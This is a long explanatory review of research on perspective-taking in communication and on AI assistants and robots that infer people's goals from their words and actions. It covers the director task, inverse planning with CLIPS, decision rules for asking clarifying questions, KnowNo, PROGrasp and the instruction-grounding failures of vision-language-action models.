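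Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference*, found that what the speaker could see affected interpretation early, in a situation with nothing unusual about it. On hearing an adjective, listeners quickly narrowed the candidates to objects that contrasted with something both people could see. This casts doubt on the idea that listeners at first consult only their own view and use the speaker's view just to correct mistakes. Keysar and colleagues had allowed for a weaker version, in which knowing what the speaker can see makes a hidden object less likely to come to mind but doesn't exclude it. That version is compatible with both the early effects and listeners occasionally choosing the wrong candle.

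### Attention or perspective?

Rubio-Fernández (2016) argues in *The director task* that Keysar's task doesn't reliably measure whether people consider what someone else knows. A listener can do perfectly by ignoring the covered slots, which takes attention but no thought about the director's mind. The task also requires listeners to set aside the fact that, in ordinary life, people know about many things they can't currently see. A colleague may ask for a folder she can't see because she remembers where she left it.

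To test this, Rubio-Fernández had 21 pairs of students play a simpler version on two computers. Each listener saw four objects, one of them in a grey cell that was supposed to be empty on the director's screen. In the second half of the game, the researcher secretly moved the director's grey cell, so the director could see the object that the listener believed was hidden. A director who saw an orange fish and a blue fish would ask for "the orange fish". The listener might wonder why the director mentioned the colour, since "the fish" should have been enough for someone who could see only one.

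Sixteen of the 21 listeners came to suspect that the director could sometimes see into the grey cell, and they could give examples. To suspect this, they had to keep track of the hidden object and think about what the director knew. Four others noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the grey cell. By the usual measures of the director task, these four would have looked best at taking the director's perspective, although they were probably thinking about it less than the others.

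This is a good reason not to treat the error rate as a measure of people's ability to understand other minds. It matters less to a speaker who wants a particular candle, because the listener has moved the wrong one whether he forgot her point of view or failed to keep his attention away from the covered slot.

### Sharing the effort

Taking another person's perspective can be hard work. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, argue that how much of it each person should do depends on how much they expect the other to do. A speaker can guard against misunderstanding by adding words, and a listener can do so by keeping in mind what the speaker can see. If one of them does enough, the other can save the effort.

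A simplified version of their model shows how this works for a listener who can see the intended object and one other object that is hidden from the speaker. Let p be the chance that her words also fit the hidden object. Let v be the weight he gives to her view, from 0 if he ignores it to 1 if he takes it fully into account, and let k be the cost of taking it fully into account. When the words fit both objects and he ignores her view, he picks the wrong one half the time. His overall payoff is

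1 − p × (1 − v)/2 − k × v

The first two terms give his chance of choosing correctly, and the last is the effort he spends. With k at 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Speaker | p | Listener ignores her view | Listener takes her view fully into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Terse | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The listener does better to rely on his own view when dealing with the informative speaker, even though he will be wrong in one case out of 20. If he does the same with the terse speaker, he will be wrong half the time. In this simple version, considering the speaker's view is worth the effort whenever p is greater than 2k, which is 0.2 here.

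In the full model, each person is also unsure how much weight the other gives to the difference in views, and a moderate effort can be best for both. With the same penalty for effort, the best weight was 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener. The speaker switches from "the blue square" to the longer "the blue checked square" at a weight just below 0.33. A listener who always kept the speaker's view in mind wouldn't need the extra word, but the speaker can't count on that.

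Hawkins and colleagues tested how speakers describe objects, using 83 pairs of people online. The speaker typed a description of one object in a grid, and in some trials curtains hid one or more cells from her. Even when the target's shape distinguished it from everything she could see, she used an average of 1.25 more words if there were curtains. When nothing was hidden, a visible object of the same shape as the target added 0.56 words. Speakers therefore allowed for possible objects behind the curtains.

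To study listeners, the researchers returned to the more cluttered grids of the director task, with 116 pairs. Some directors had to use short descriptions from an earlier study by Keysar's group for the critical objects, while others wrote their own. Listeners tried to move the hidden object in 51% of critical trials with the scripted descriptions, but in only 20% with the free ones. In one grid, "the tape" could mean either a cassette or a roll of tape, and a director without a script might write "the clear audio cassette tape". Independent judges found that the scripted descriptions fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, whereas the free descriptions fitted the intended object much better.

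The listeners' low effort was therefore reasonable given how people normally describe things, but it led to errors when directors followed a script. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because directors with a script wrote their own messages in some of the other trials, and these were often very detailed, such as "the red over ear headphones" when there was only one pair. Listeners who had come to expect this much help may have been especially unprepared for "the tape". A terse speaker alone also isn't enough to cause mistakes, since listeners made almost none in a pilot study with simple shapes, where the hidden cells were easy to track.

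Across both groups, listeners' errors fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues take this as evidence that listeners put in more effort after learning how little they could rely on the speaker's words. Practice probably helped too, because listeners were told about their mistakes and asked to try again.

Extra words from the director didn't always prevent mistakes. The worst item for directors without a script was a brush, because almost any description of the visible brush also fitted the hidden one. The director couldn't know which detail would tell them apart. Only the listener could avoid the mistake, because he could see both brushes and knew that one was hidden from the director.

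## Inferring the goal behind an instruction

The listener looking for the right brush could use only the director's words and viewpoint. Outside the laboratory, a helper has often seen what the speaker was doing just before she spoke. If she is walking towards one of two doors and says "Can you hold that door?", he can tell which one she means by working out where she is going.

This is an example of *inverse planning*, which means inferring someone's goal by asking which goal would make sense of their actions and words. The method is inverse because ordinary planning starts from a goal and looks for actions that reach it. The assistant that did much better than the efficient literal assistant in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' grid-world puzzle uses inverse planning. It is called CLIPS, short for "cooperative language-guided inverse plan search".

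### Three red keys

In the puzzle, only the person can pick up the four gems. A key opens only doors of its own colour and disappears after one use. In one problem, the person takes a few steps and asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" There are three red keys, numbered 1, 2 and 4. CLIPS infers that she wants the yellow gem, so it fetches Key 2, which she needs to reach it.

CLIPS reaches this conclusion by modelling how the person came to act and speak as she did. It begins by treating the four gems as equally likely goals. For each gem, it works out a plan for both players with a low joint cost, including who should fetch which key and who should open which door. It assumes that the person has such a plan in mind, carries out her own part and expects the assistant to do the rest. She may not follow the plan perfectly, so the probability of each action is

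P(action | plan) ∝ exp(−β × expected cost of reaching the gem after that action)

where β is her rationality. CLIPS doesn't assume a single value for β, but considers 33 of them, from 1/8 to 32.

CLIPS treats her instruction as a partial summary of the plan. In the model, she looks some way ahead, picks out the actions people tend to mention, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and puts up to three of them into words. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use those words. "Can you pass me the red key?" is likely if the plan has the assistant handing her a red key, and unlikely if she needs only a blue key. Because the summary is partial, a plan that requires two red keys could also lead to this request.

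CLIPS then combines the evidence:

P(goal | steps, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(steps | goal) × P(words | goal)

In a simplified version with made-up numbers, each gem requires a single key. The four goals start out equally likely, so only the other two terms matter.

| Goal | Key needed | P(steps given goal) | P(words given goal) | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | Key 2 (red) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
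| Red gem | Key 1 (red) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Green gem | Key 4 (red) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Blue gem | A blue key | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the yellow gem fits both her words and her steps well. Her words alone would leave the yellow, red and green gems equally likely, and her steps alone would leave yellow and blue tied.

The assistant still has to decide what to do, and CLIPS doesn't simply act on the most likely goal. For each possible action a, it averages the cost of reaching each gem, weighted by how likely the person is to want it:

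expected cost of a = Σ P(goal | steps, words) × cost of reaching that goal after a

Suppose the two players need 14 more steps if the assistant starts with the right key and 20 if it starts with a wrong one. Starting with Key 2 takes an expected 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 20 = 15.5 steps. Starting with Key 1 takes an expected 0.125 × 14 + 0.875 × 20 = 19.25 steps.

Distance still affects which key the assistant should pick up first. If Key 1 is close enough that starting there would save 3 steps whichever gem she wants, its expected total falls to 16.25 steps, still slightly too many to make it the better choice. If starting there would save 4 steps, the assistant should pick up Key 1 first, even though she probably needs Key 2 as well. Like the efficient literal assistant, CLIPS minimises steps, but it counts the steps needed to get her to the gem she probably wants.

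### Why the assistant ignores its own behaviour

The joint plan includes moves for both the person and the assistant, but only the person's moves are evidence of the goal, because the assistant doesn't know what the goal is. An outsider watching two players who both know the goal could reasonably use both players' moves.

Using its own actions as evidence of the person's goal can badly mislead the assistant. Suppose that under the plan for the yellow gem, the assistant would stand still on any given turn with probability 0.3, because it ought to be fetching a key. Under a plan that needs no help, the probability is 0.9. If the assistant has stood still for five turns while watching the person, this evidence favours the second plan by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. The assistant would conclude that she doesn't need help and keep standing still. If it had instead set off towards the nearest red key,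 it could take each step as further evidence that she wanted that key.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that some earlier models of cooperation made this mistake. They avoid it by treating the assistant's actions as interventions, an idea from Judea Pearl's work on causation. If someone pushes a barometer's needle, its position no longer indicates the weather. CLIPS takes account of what its actions have changed, such as a door that is now open, and of what the person does next, but it doesn't count its own choice of action as evidence of her goal.

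### Testing the cheapest satisfier

The efficient literal assistant turns "Can you pass me the red key?" into the condition that the assistant has picked up some red key and the person now holds it. A planner then finds the way to meet this condition with the least effort, which may involve both players walking to a convenient meeting point. Unlike the selection rule, which counts only the acting agent's effort, the planner also counts the person's, but its plan still ends with the handover.

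The researchers scored each assistant by comparing the keys and doors it chose with the best choices for the person's actual goal. *Precision* is the share of its choices that were right, and *recall* is the share of the right choices that it made. An assistant that fetches one correct key when the person needs two has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. The figures quoted earlier, 65% for the literal assistant and 97% for CLIPS, are precision.

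They also asked 100 people to play the assistant's role. Each saw 15 of the 30 problems and chose which keys to pick up or doors to unlock, with a bonus for accuracy. The last column below shows how much effort each assistant left to the person in the puzzle, relative to CLIPS.

| Who chose the help | Precision | Recall | Person's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, random match | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.52 |
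| Literal, cheapest match | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.58 |
| Inverse planning from steps only | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.46 |
| Inverse planning from words only | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| CLIPS (steps and words) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Human participants | 0.83 | 0.85 | not measured |

Choosing the cheapest match improved precision by only 0.07 over choosing at random, and with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.04, chance could easily explain the difference. The cheapest match also left the person with slightly more to do than a random match did, though that difference is too small to mean much.

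The most informative comparison is with the version of inverse planning that used only words, because it had the same sentence as the literal assistants and, like them, ignored the person's steps. It did much better than they did by inferring which plan would have led her to say those words. A red key that opens no useful door is a poor candidate however close it is, and the assistant can work this out without watching her move. Most of the literal assistants' errors therefore didn't come from a lack of evidence about her movements.

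Her steps alone were weak evidence in this test because the assistant had to settle on its beliefs when she finished speaking. When the researchers let it keep updating its beliefs as she moved, the precision of the steps-only version rose from 0.43 to 0.88 and its recall from 0.40 to 0.90. CLIPS did better, reaching 1.00 on both, because it could use her words to help from the start.

People didn't choose the match that took the least effort either. Their choices had a correlation of only 0.47 with the efficient literal assistant's, compared with 0.96 for CLIPS. Even the random literal assistant's choices were slightly closer to theirs, at 0.54.

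Apart from their choice of key, two details of the comparison put the literal assistants at a disadvantage. They relied on a language model to interpret each sentence, and the scores average over ten interpretations, some of which may have been wrong. They also stopped helping once they had complied, leaving the person to finish alone, while CLIPS kept helping until she had the gem. The figures for her effort therefore partly reflect how long the assistant helped, so precision is a fairer measure of whether the assistant picked the right thing.

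### When the right help goes beyond the words

In some of the problems, none of the satisfiers would be enough for the person to reach her goal. In one, she asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS brings both, while the literal assistants bring one and leave her to deal with the second door herself.

An assistant that brings more than the speaker asked for could easily become a nuisance, like the helper in Grice's example who hands over too many screws. CLIPS has a reason to bring the second key because every sensible plan for the red gem includes it. A third key would take more effort to bring without getting the speaker any closer to her goal.

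Inferring the goal can also settle how many things a plural refers to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set 25 further problems in a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible goals. In one, the person puts three plates on the table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" Bringing two of each would satisfy the wording and mean less to carry, but someone setting a table for three wants three of each. Across the 25 problems, the literal assistant had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.70. CLIPS had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00, so it brought everything the person needed and occasionally something she didn't.

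Sometimes the assistant can choose well without knowing the goal. In another of the grid problems, the person asks it to unlock a red door, and there are two, Doors 2 and 3. CLIPS estimates that she probably wants the blue gem but may want the green one. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, but opening it would leave the green gem out of reach. CLIPS opens Door 3 because it leads to both gems, although the route is slightly longer.

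To measure the effect of this caution, the researchers built a version that picked one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and acted as if that goal were certain. It opened Door 2 in 66% of runs. Across the 30 grid problems, its precision and recall were both 0.91 instead of 0.97, and its plans were 9% longer. In the household problems, precision fell from 0.87 to 0.59.

Averaging over goals doesn't help the assistant when its beliefs are badly wrong. In one grid problem, the person took an inefficient route to the gem she wanted. CLIPS models people as fairly efficient, so it inferred the wrong goal and confidently gave the wrong help. The version that picked goals at random sometimes got this problem right by luck.

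### Larger worlds and newer models

The test suited CLIPS in several ways. Each grid had only four possible goals, so CLIPS could check every one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues decided by hand which kinds of action a person would mention. A simulated person completed each task, following an efficient joint plan where it could, much as CLIPS expects people to do. Real people may have goals that aren't on the list, or may not have planned anything for the assistant.

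The language models in the study are now outdated. For the grid problems, CLIPS used a small model related to GPT-3 that OpenAI withdrew in January 2024. The researchers also gave the puzzles directly to GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, and its precision and recall were only 0.39 and 0.37. It often misread the picture, inventing labels for keys or missing which door blocked which gem, so its scores are weak evidence about whether a language model can infer a goal from a scene it has understood.

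Later work on the same puzzle gave the model the layout as text. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, tested GPT-4 on 25 of the grids with 55 instructions, some of them impossible or irrelevant. It completed tasks more accurately when prompted to check each instruction against Grice's maxims. For example, if the person needed two blue keys but mentioned only one, the model was supposed to detect that the request gave too little information and infer the rest.

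*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) compared language models with people on 20 scenarios, 12 of which had incomplete or ambiguous instructions. In one, the person walks up to a red door and asks for the red key, but there is a yellow door behind the red one, so the assistant should bring keys for both. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as the 52 human participants when their prompts included seven worked examples. The people had seen only two, which somewhat favours the models, but the results still show that a language model can make this kind of inference without the explicit calculation that CLIPS performs.

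The results are much worse when there are more goals the person might have. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 400 household episodes from the HandMeThat v2 benchmark, covering 25 types of goal. In each episode, a person does several things around the house and then asks a robot for something in vague terms. The text lists every object and its relevant properties, so the model doesn't have to interpret an image.

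When the words were enough to identify the object, GPT-5 chose correctly 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the prompt. When it had to infer the person's goal from what she had been doing, its accuracy fell to 18%. It scored 7% to 8% in the two hardest groups, one that also required reasoning about her choice of words and one where the answer was uncertain without knowing her preferences.

One prompt asked the model to infer the goal before choosing an action, as inverse planning does, and the other added computer-generated stories and pictures of each step. Their results did not reliably differ, which makes sense if the difficulty was working out the goal rather than picturing the scene. GPT-5 had only one attempt at each episode, and models newer than this 2025 one may do better. Even so, the contrast with the key puzzles suggests that success with four gems on a small grid is a poor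 predictor of success in a home.

Other researchers have tried to remove the limits directly. Many start from the *assistance game*, a mathematical model in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at first. CLIPS is an approximate way of playing such a game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach to building in the video game Minecraft, which has far too many possible structures to consider one by one. Assistants trained on this game did better than those trained roughly the way developers train chatbots. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) drops the fixed list. A language model proposes possible goals during a conversation, discards those that become unlikely and ranks the rest. Keeping such a list helped the assistant act on the user's preferences in three kinds of task.

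A longer list of goals doesn't help if the assistant is wrong about how the person speaks. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a speaker tells a builder where to put coloured blocks. The speaker sometimes leaves out a colour or a number, as in "stack two blocks". The natural assumption is that she wants the same colour as in the last structure. One speaker, Pia, always meant this. Another, Lisa, meant something else in 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions, though everything she did say was true.

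With Pia, GPT-5.1 made the natural assumption 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%. With Lisa, GPT-5.1 made it 79% of the time and Gemini 70%, while Claude's rate didn't change. The natural assumption may still have been the best guess, since Lisa's instructions gave no hint of what she wanted instead. But a builder who had noticed the pattern should have been less sure of it. On a four-point scale, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's 0.28 points and Claude's only 0.1. An assistant that infers goals from words therefore also needs to keep learning how far it can trust each speaker to leave out only what they think is obvious.

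### Saying what to take or saying what matters

A speaker who knows that the helper is trying to infer her goal can make the inference easier. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study this for actions. Suppose two first moves are equally good for the task. A helper who assumes that the person is only doing the task learns nothing from which one she picks. If both know that she may be using her moves to teach, she can pick the one that signals her goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in one class of assistance games this settles the goal in a single step, while the usual methods of inference can't get past a certain limit.

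Speakers have a similar choice between naming the thing they want and saying what makes it useful. The woman at the desk could say "Bring me folder B", or she could say "I need whatever has the latest contract in it". The first request is easier to follow, but the second will still work tomorrow if the latest contract is in another folder.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out when each is better in *How to talk so AI will learn*. They call the second kind of remark a "description", meaning a statement about value rather than a phrase that picks out an object. In their game, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. Each patch contains three of nine types, and the tourist takes one. A mushroom's value depends on its color and markings. Green adds 2 points, blue subtracts 2, and red adds nothing. Spots add 1 point, stripes subtract 1, and having no markings adds nothing.

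Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (1 point), a plain red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). The guide can say "take the spotted red one" or "green is worth 2 points". The tourist gets 1 point in this patch by following the instruction. If the guide gives the statement instead, the tourist has to pick at random because no mushroom here is green, and gets 0 points on average.

In later patches, which the guide can't see, the instruction is much less useful. A third of them contain a spotted red mushroom. In the others, a tourist who takes the instruction literally picks at random, so the average is 0.25 points per patch. The statement about green lets the tourist choose a green mushroom whenever there is one, which raises the average to about 1.29.

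| Patches visited | Total from "take the spotted red one" | Total from "green is worth 2 points" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3.86 |

The better remark therefore depends on how long the listener will be acting alone. People seem to understand this. When 99 online participants played the guide, they mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and mostly made statements about value to those going on to other patches. Nearly all participants used both kinds of remark.

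Sumers and colleagues then asked what a listener could learn by reasoning about why the guide chose a remark. A pragmatic listener that hears "take the spotted red one" can infer that spots are probably good and look for them elsewhere. It can also infer that the guide was probably thinking mainly about the present patch, and so avoid reading too much into the advice. Given the participants' 2,772 remarks, a literal listener averaged 0.79 points in future patches and this pragmatic listener averaged 0.94.

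All of this gain came from instructions, where the pragmatic listener earned 0.42 points more than the literal one. On statements about value, it earned 0.07 points less, a small but statistically reliable loss.

The loss came from the model's wrong assumption that guides care only about how many points the tourist earns, and so might exaggerate, saying that spots are worth 2 points when they are worth 1. The pragmatic listener therefore treated the numbers it received as unreliable. But participants nearly always gave the true value, even when exaggerating would have earned the tourist more, so the literal listener's interpretation was correct.

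However, taking *instructions* literally had a lasting disadvantage. In 57% of them, the guide named a mushroom that was the best in the current patch but not the best of all nine. In a further simulation, where listeners could also learn from the points they earned, the literal listener kept taking plain green mushrooms as instructed, even after its own experience suggested that spotted green ones were worth more.

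## When a robot should ask which object is meant

A helper that has considered the speaker's words, her movements and her probable goal may still be unsure which folder she wants. It can bring its best guess, or it can ask her. Which is better depends on how sure it is, how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble it would be to ask.

### The act-or-ask rule

Let p be the probability that the best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and q the cost of a question that settles the matter. Acting on the guess has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, while asking costs q whatever the answer is. The helper should therefore ask when

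(1 − p) × L > q

Suppose the helper is 70% sure that she wants folder A, and asking her has a loss of 2. If bringing the wrong folder has a loss of 10, bringing A has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the helper should ask. If the loss for the wrong folder is only 5, the expected loss is 1.5, and the helper should bring A. The two options are equally good when the loss for the wrong folder is about 6.7.

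L depends on what happens to the object. If she had told the helper to shred the contents of the blue folder, nobody could undo a mistake, and L might be 1000. The helper should ask unless p is at least 1 − 2/1000, or 0.998. Even at 99% certainty, the expected loss from acting without asking is 10, compared with 2 for asking.

Here, p is the probability that she would accept the object, whether or not she had it in mind. If she would accept any blue folder, p is 1 and the robot has no reason to ask.

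The rule gives sensible answers only if L includes what the speaker loses. If the helper brings the wrong folder, the speaker may waste time or send a client the wrong contract, but neither takes any effort from the helper. A helper that counts only its own effort therefore sets L near zero. Its expected loss is then near zero however unsure it is. Any question takes at least a little effort, so it never asks. Counting a second trip may not change this. If going back for the other folder raises L to 5, the expected loss is 1.5, still less than the effort of asking.

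Real questions don't always settle the matter. If r is the probability of picking the right object after asking, asking costs q + (1 − r) × L, and the rule becomes

(r − p) × L > q

With p at 0.7, L at 10 and q at 2, the question is worth asking only if r is above 0.9.

### "This one?"

*Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that decided for itself whether to ask which object a person meant. Two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons were on a table in front of the robot, and a person asked for one of the six by speaking and pointing. The robot tracked the probability that each item was the one requested, and it could pick one, wait, or point at one and ask, "This one?"

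The researchers gave the robot 10 points for a right pick and deducted 12.5 for a wrong one, 6 for a question and 1 for waiting. A wrong pick was therefore 22.5 points worse than a right one. If one question is enough to identify the object, the robot should ask under the rule when p, the probability that its pick is right, is below 1 − 6/22.5, or about 0.73. The robot actually searched two actions ahead for the best expected score instead of using this formula. If someone says "marker" without pointing, each of the two markers has a probability of one half, so picking one has an expected loss of 11.25 points relative to a right pick, while asking loses 6. Either answer identifies the marker, because "no" leaves only the other one.

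Sixteen people each made 54 requests, divided equally among three versions of the robot. One version never asked questions, and another always asked at least one and kept asking until it was 95% confident. The third asked only when it calculated that asking was the better choice. For half of the people, the items were close together and far from the speaker, which made pointing less useful. For the others, the items were spread out.

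With the items close together, selective asking was 11.1% more accurate on average than never asking. It took 0.59 seconds longer, a difference that could be due to chance, and was 1.05 seconds faster than always asking. With the items spread out, all three versions were right more than 97% of the time, and always asking added 3.28 seconds for no clear benefit. In Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017), Rosen gives this as the reason for not asking when the robot is certain.

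Asking constantly didn't give the highest accuracy in the crowded layout, although the researchers had expected it to. The speech software repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand", so each extra question added another chance of error. Never asking didn't save time in the easy layout either. When that version was unsure, it could only wait for the person to say more, and the person didn't realise it was waiting.

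Asking "This one?" is also a slow way to search among many objects, because a "no" rules out only one of them. In *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (Yang, Lou and Choi, 2022), a robot asked about features such as colour and location before pointing. It found the right object 92.69% of the time and asked an average of 1.71 questions, while two earlier systems needed more.

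### Asking about a need

People sometimes say what they need without naming an object. *PROGrasp* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for remarks such as "I am thirsty" or "My device runs out of battery". The system looks at a picture of the scene, finds objects that might meet the need and asks about one of them. If the user says "I am starving", it might ask, "Should I get a banana?"

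When the user replies, the system gives each candidate x a score:

score(x) = P(answer | x, question)^0.9 × P(x | conversation)^0.1

The first term estimates how likely someone who wanted x would be to give that answer. A pragmatic listener applies the same kind of backward reasoning to a request. The second term is how well x fits the conversation so far.

Kang and colleagues tested PROGrasp on a real robot arm in 100 scenes, 60 of which were ambiguous. It identified the intended object in 80% of the ambiguous scenes and 90% of the others, compared with 42% and 78% for a version that asked no questions. If the whole conversation counts as a loss of 2, it is worth having in the ambiguous scenes when L is above about 5.3, and in the others only when L is above about 16.7. PROGrasp doesn't decide whether to ask, because it holds a fixed number of rounds, normally three.

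Most of the improvement came from asking questions. A version that asked questions but didn't use the first term of the score identified the object in 77% of the ambiguous scenes and 90% of the others. PROGrasp was much worse at picking objects up than at identifying them, and grasped the right object in only half of all the scenes.

The value of another question falls quickly. On a separate set of pictures, PROGrasp precisely located the object 54% of the time after one round, 77% after two and 79% after three. If each question carries a penalty of 2, the second is worth asking when L is above about 8.7, but the third only when L is above 100.

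*Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives "I'm thirsty" as an example of an ambiguous request to a robot that must also explore an unfamiliar room to find something suitable.

### Calibrating the decision to ask

The rule needs a reliable value for p. A language model can score the possible actions, but it may give a high score to a wrong one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that can use such scores even when they are inaccurate.

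In one KnowNo example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores all five, and KnowNo uses the scores to choose a set of plausible options. The robot acts if the set has exactly one member and asks the person to choose if it has more than one.

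To decide how high a score an option needs, KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that calibrates the scores on past examples. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, it works like this:

1. People label the right option in each of the 400 examples.
2. For each example, the system calculates an error, which is 1 minus the score the model gave to the right option.
3. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 341st as the threshold t. (The number comes from 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up.)
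4. In a new situation, it keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − t.

Suppose t is 0.8, so the robot keeps any option that scores at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, the robot keeps both and asks which is meant. If they score 0.9 and 0.05, it puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its error is equally likely to fall in any of 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 341, which puts the right option in the set, is 341/401, or just over 85%. This chance is the same however bad the model's scores are. A worse model makes larger errors on the examples, which raises t and makes the robot ask more often.

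The 85% is an average over all the sets of examples the researchers might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a lower figure. KnowNo therefore uses a slightly stricter threshold, chosen to give a 99% chance of meeting the target with the set it has.

In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo with this target chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, it chose correctly 62% of the time. With a simpler method, which added options until their scores reached a set total, the robot had to ask in 81% of cases to do as well. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which did worse at the multiple-choice step, the robot using KnowNo still chose correctly 87% of the time but had to ask in 86% of cases.

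### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the examples, that the person answers correctly, and that the text given to the model describes the objects accurately. It covers the choice of plan but not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

The guarantee also covers all cases together, including those where the robot asks, so it is weaker for the cases where the robot acts alone. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33% of cases and had the wrong plan in 13% of all cases. The published totals don't show how many of the wrong plans came from cases where it acted alone, but if all of them did, it was wrong in about 39% of those cases.

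KnowNo doesn't use L either. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities and the cut-off is again 0.2. With scores of 0.75 and 0.25, the robot asks, even if a mistake would lose only 5 and the robot should act under the act-or-ask rule. With scores of 0.85 and 0.15, it acts, even if a mistake would lose 1000, which makes the expected loss 150.

A user could set a higher target for dangerous tasks, but this takes more examples. For a target of 99.8%, the basic method needs at least 499 examples. With only 400, the calculation requires a 401st error, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask.

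Some newer measures of success also leave out the size of the loss. *PACT* (2026) rates a robot by its "clarification utility":

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that never asks and is right 80% of the time scores 0.8. One that asks at every step and is always right scores only 0.5. If a question would settle which object is meant, asking it raises the score only when 1 − p is greater than U, where p is the chance that the robot's best guess is right and U is its current score. A robot with a score of 0.8 should therefore ask only when its best guess has less than a 20% chance of being right. That threshold may be reasonable for handing over pens, but it would be far too low for shredding documents.

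### When the words don't guide the arm

The robots described so far choose an object or a plan before they move. Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Developers train these models on recordings of robots doing tasks. The models don't necessarily list candidates or give each one a probability, so it isn't obvious what value of p to use.

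A more basic problem is that the instruction may have little effect on what the arm does. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The scenes looked so much like those in training that the model could usually infer the task from the scene alone.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models new instructions in familiar scenes. One of the models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025), touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and the object from the scene's original task in 65.6%. In one group of scenes, removing the original object raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the named object from 39.3% to 68.5%, so the original object's presence had evidently been causing some of the errors.

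Other tests used nonsense instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to pick up the salad dressing with strings such as "xxx", and the arm made nearly the same movement. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm closed on the empty spot where the dressing usually stood.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found two behaviors behind such failures. In one test of six models, they swapped the positions of the named object and another object. Five of the models almost always reached for the place where the named object had been in training. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the object's new position in 42 of 200 attempts.

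The researchers then kept the scene the same but named a different object. Three models still went where the scene's original task would have taken them, which Zhang and colleagues call a "scene shortcut". π0.5 and two related models responded to the new name, but mostly went to where that object had been in training. This is an "instruction shortcut", as when a helper hears "the blue folder" and goes to the shelf where it used to be.

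π0.5 can often locate the moved object even when its arm goes elsewhere. The name influences the arm by two routes, one through the image and one directly from the words. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. When the researchers blocked the route through the image, this fell to 0, and when they blocked the direct route, it rose to 64. A method that strengthened the first route and suppressed the second raised the rate from 22.0% to 52.6% in a larger test, without any retraining.

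Training a model on scenes where several tasks are possible makes it rely more on the instruction, but doesn't make it follow instructions reliably. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models on scenes that each allowed several tasks, so that only the instruction showed which one to do. On instructions about spatial relations, π0.5 scored 99.1 out of 100 for choosing the right target, compared with 16.0 when it had no instruction. When the researchers swapped the objects' positions, the score fell to 45.5. They note that a newer model, π0.7, reportedly follows instructions better after training on more varied data.

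More demonstrations may not be enough. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained a small model, SmolVLA, to pick up one of five objects. When the objects could be anywhere on the table, increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no meaningful difference. In another test, each object appeared where the model had seen other objects during training, but never that one. The model's success rate fell from 44% to 0%, though it still grasped something 31% of the time.

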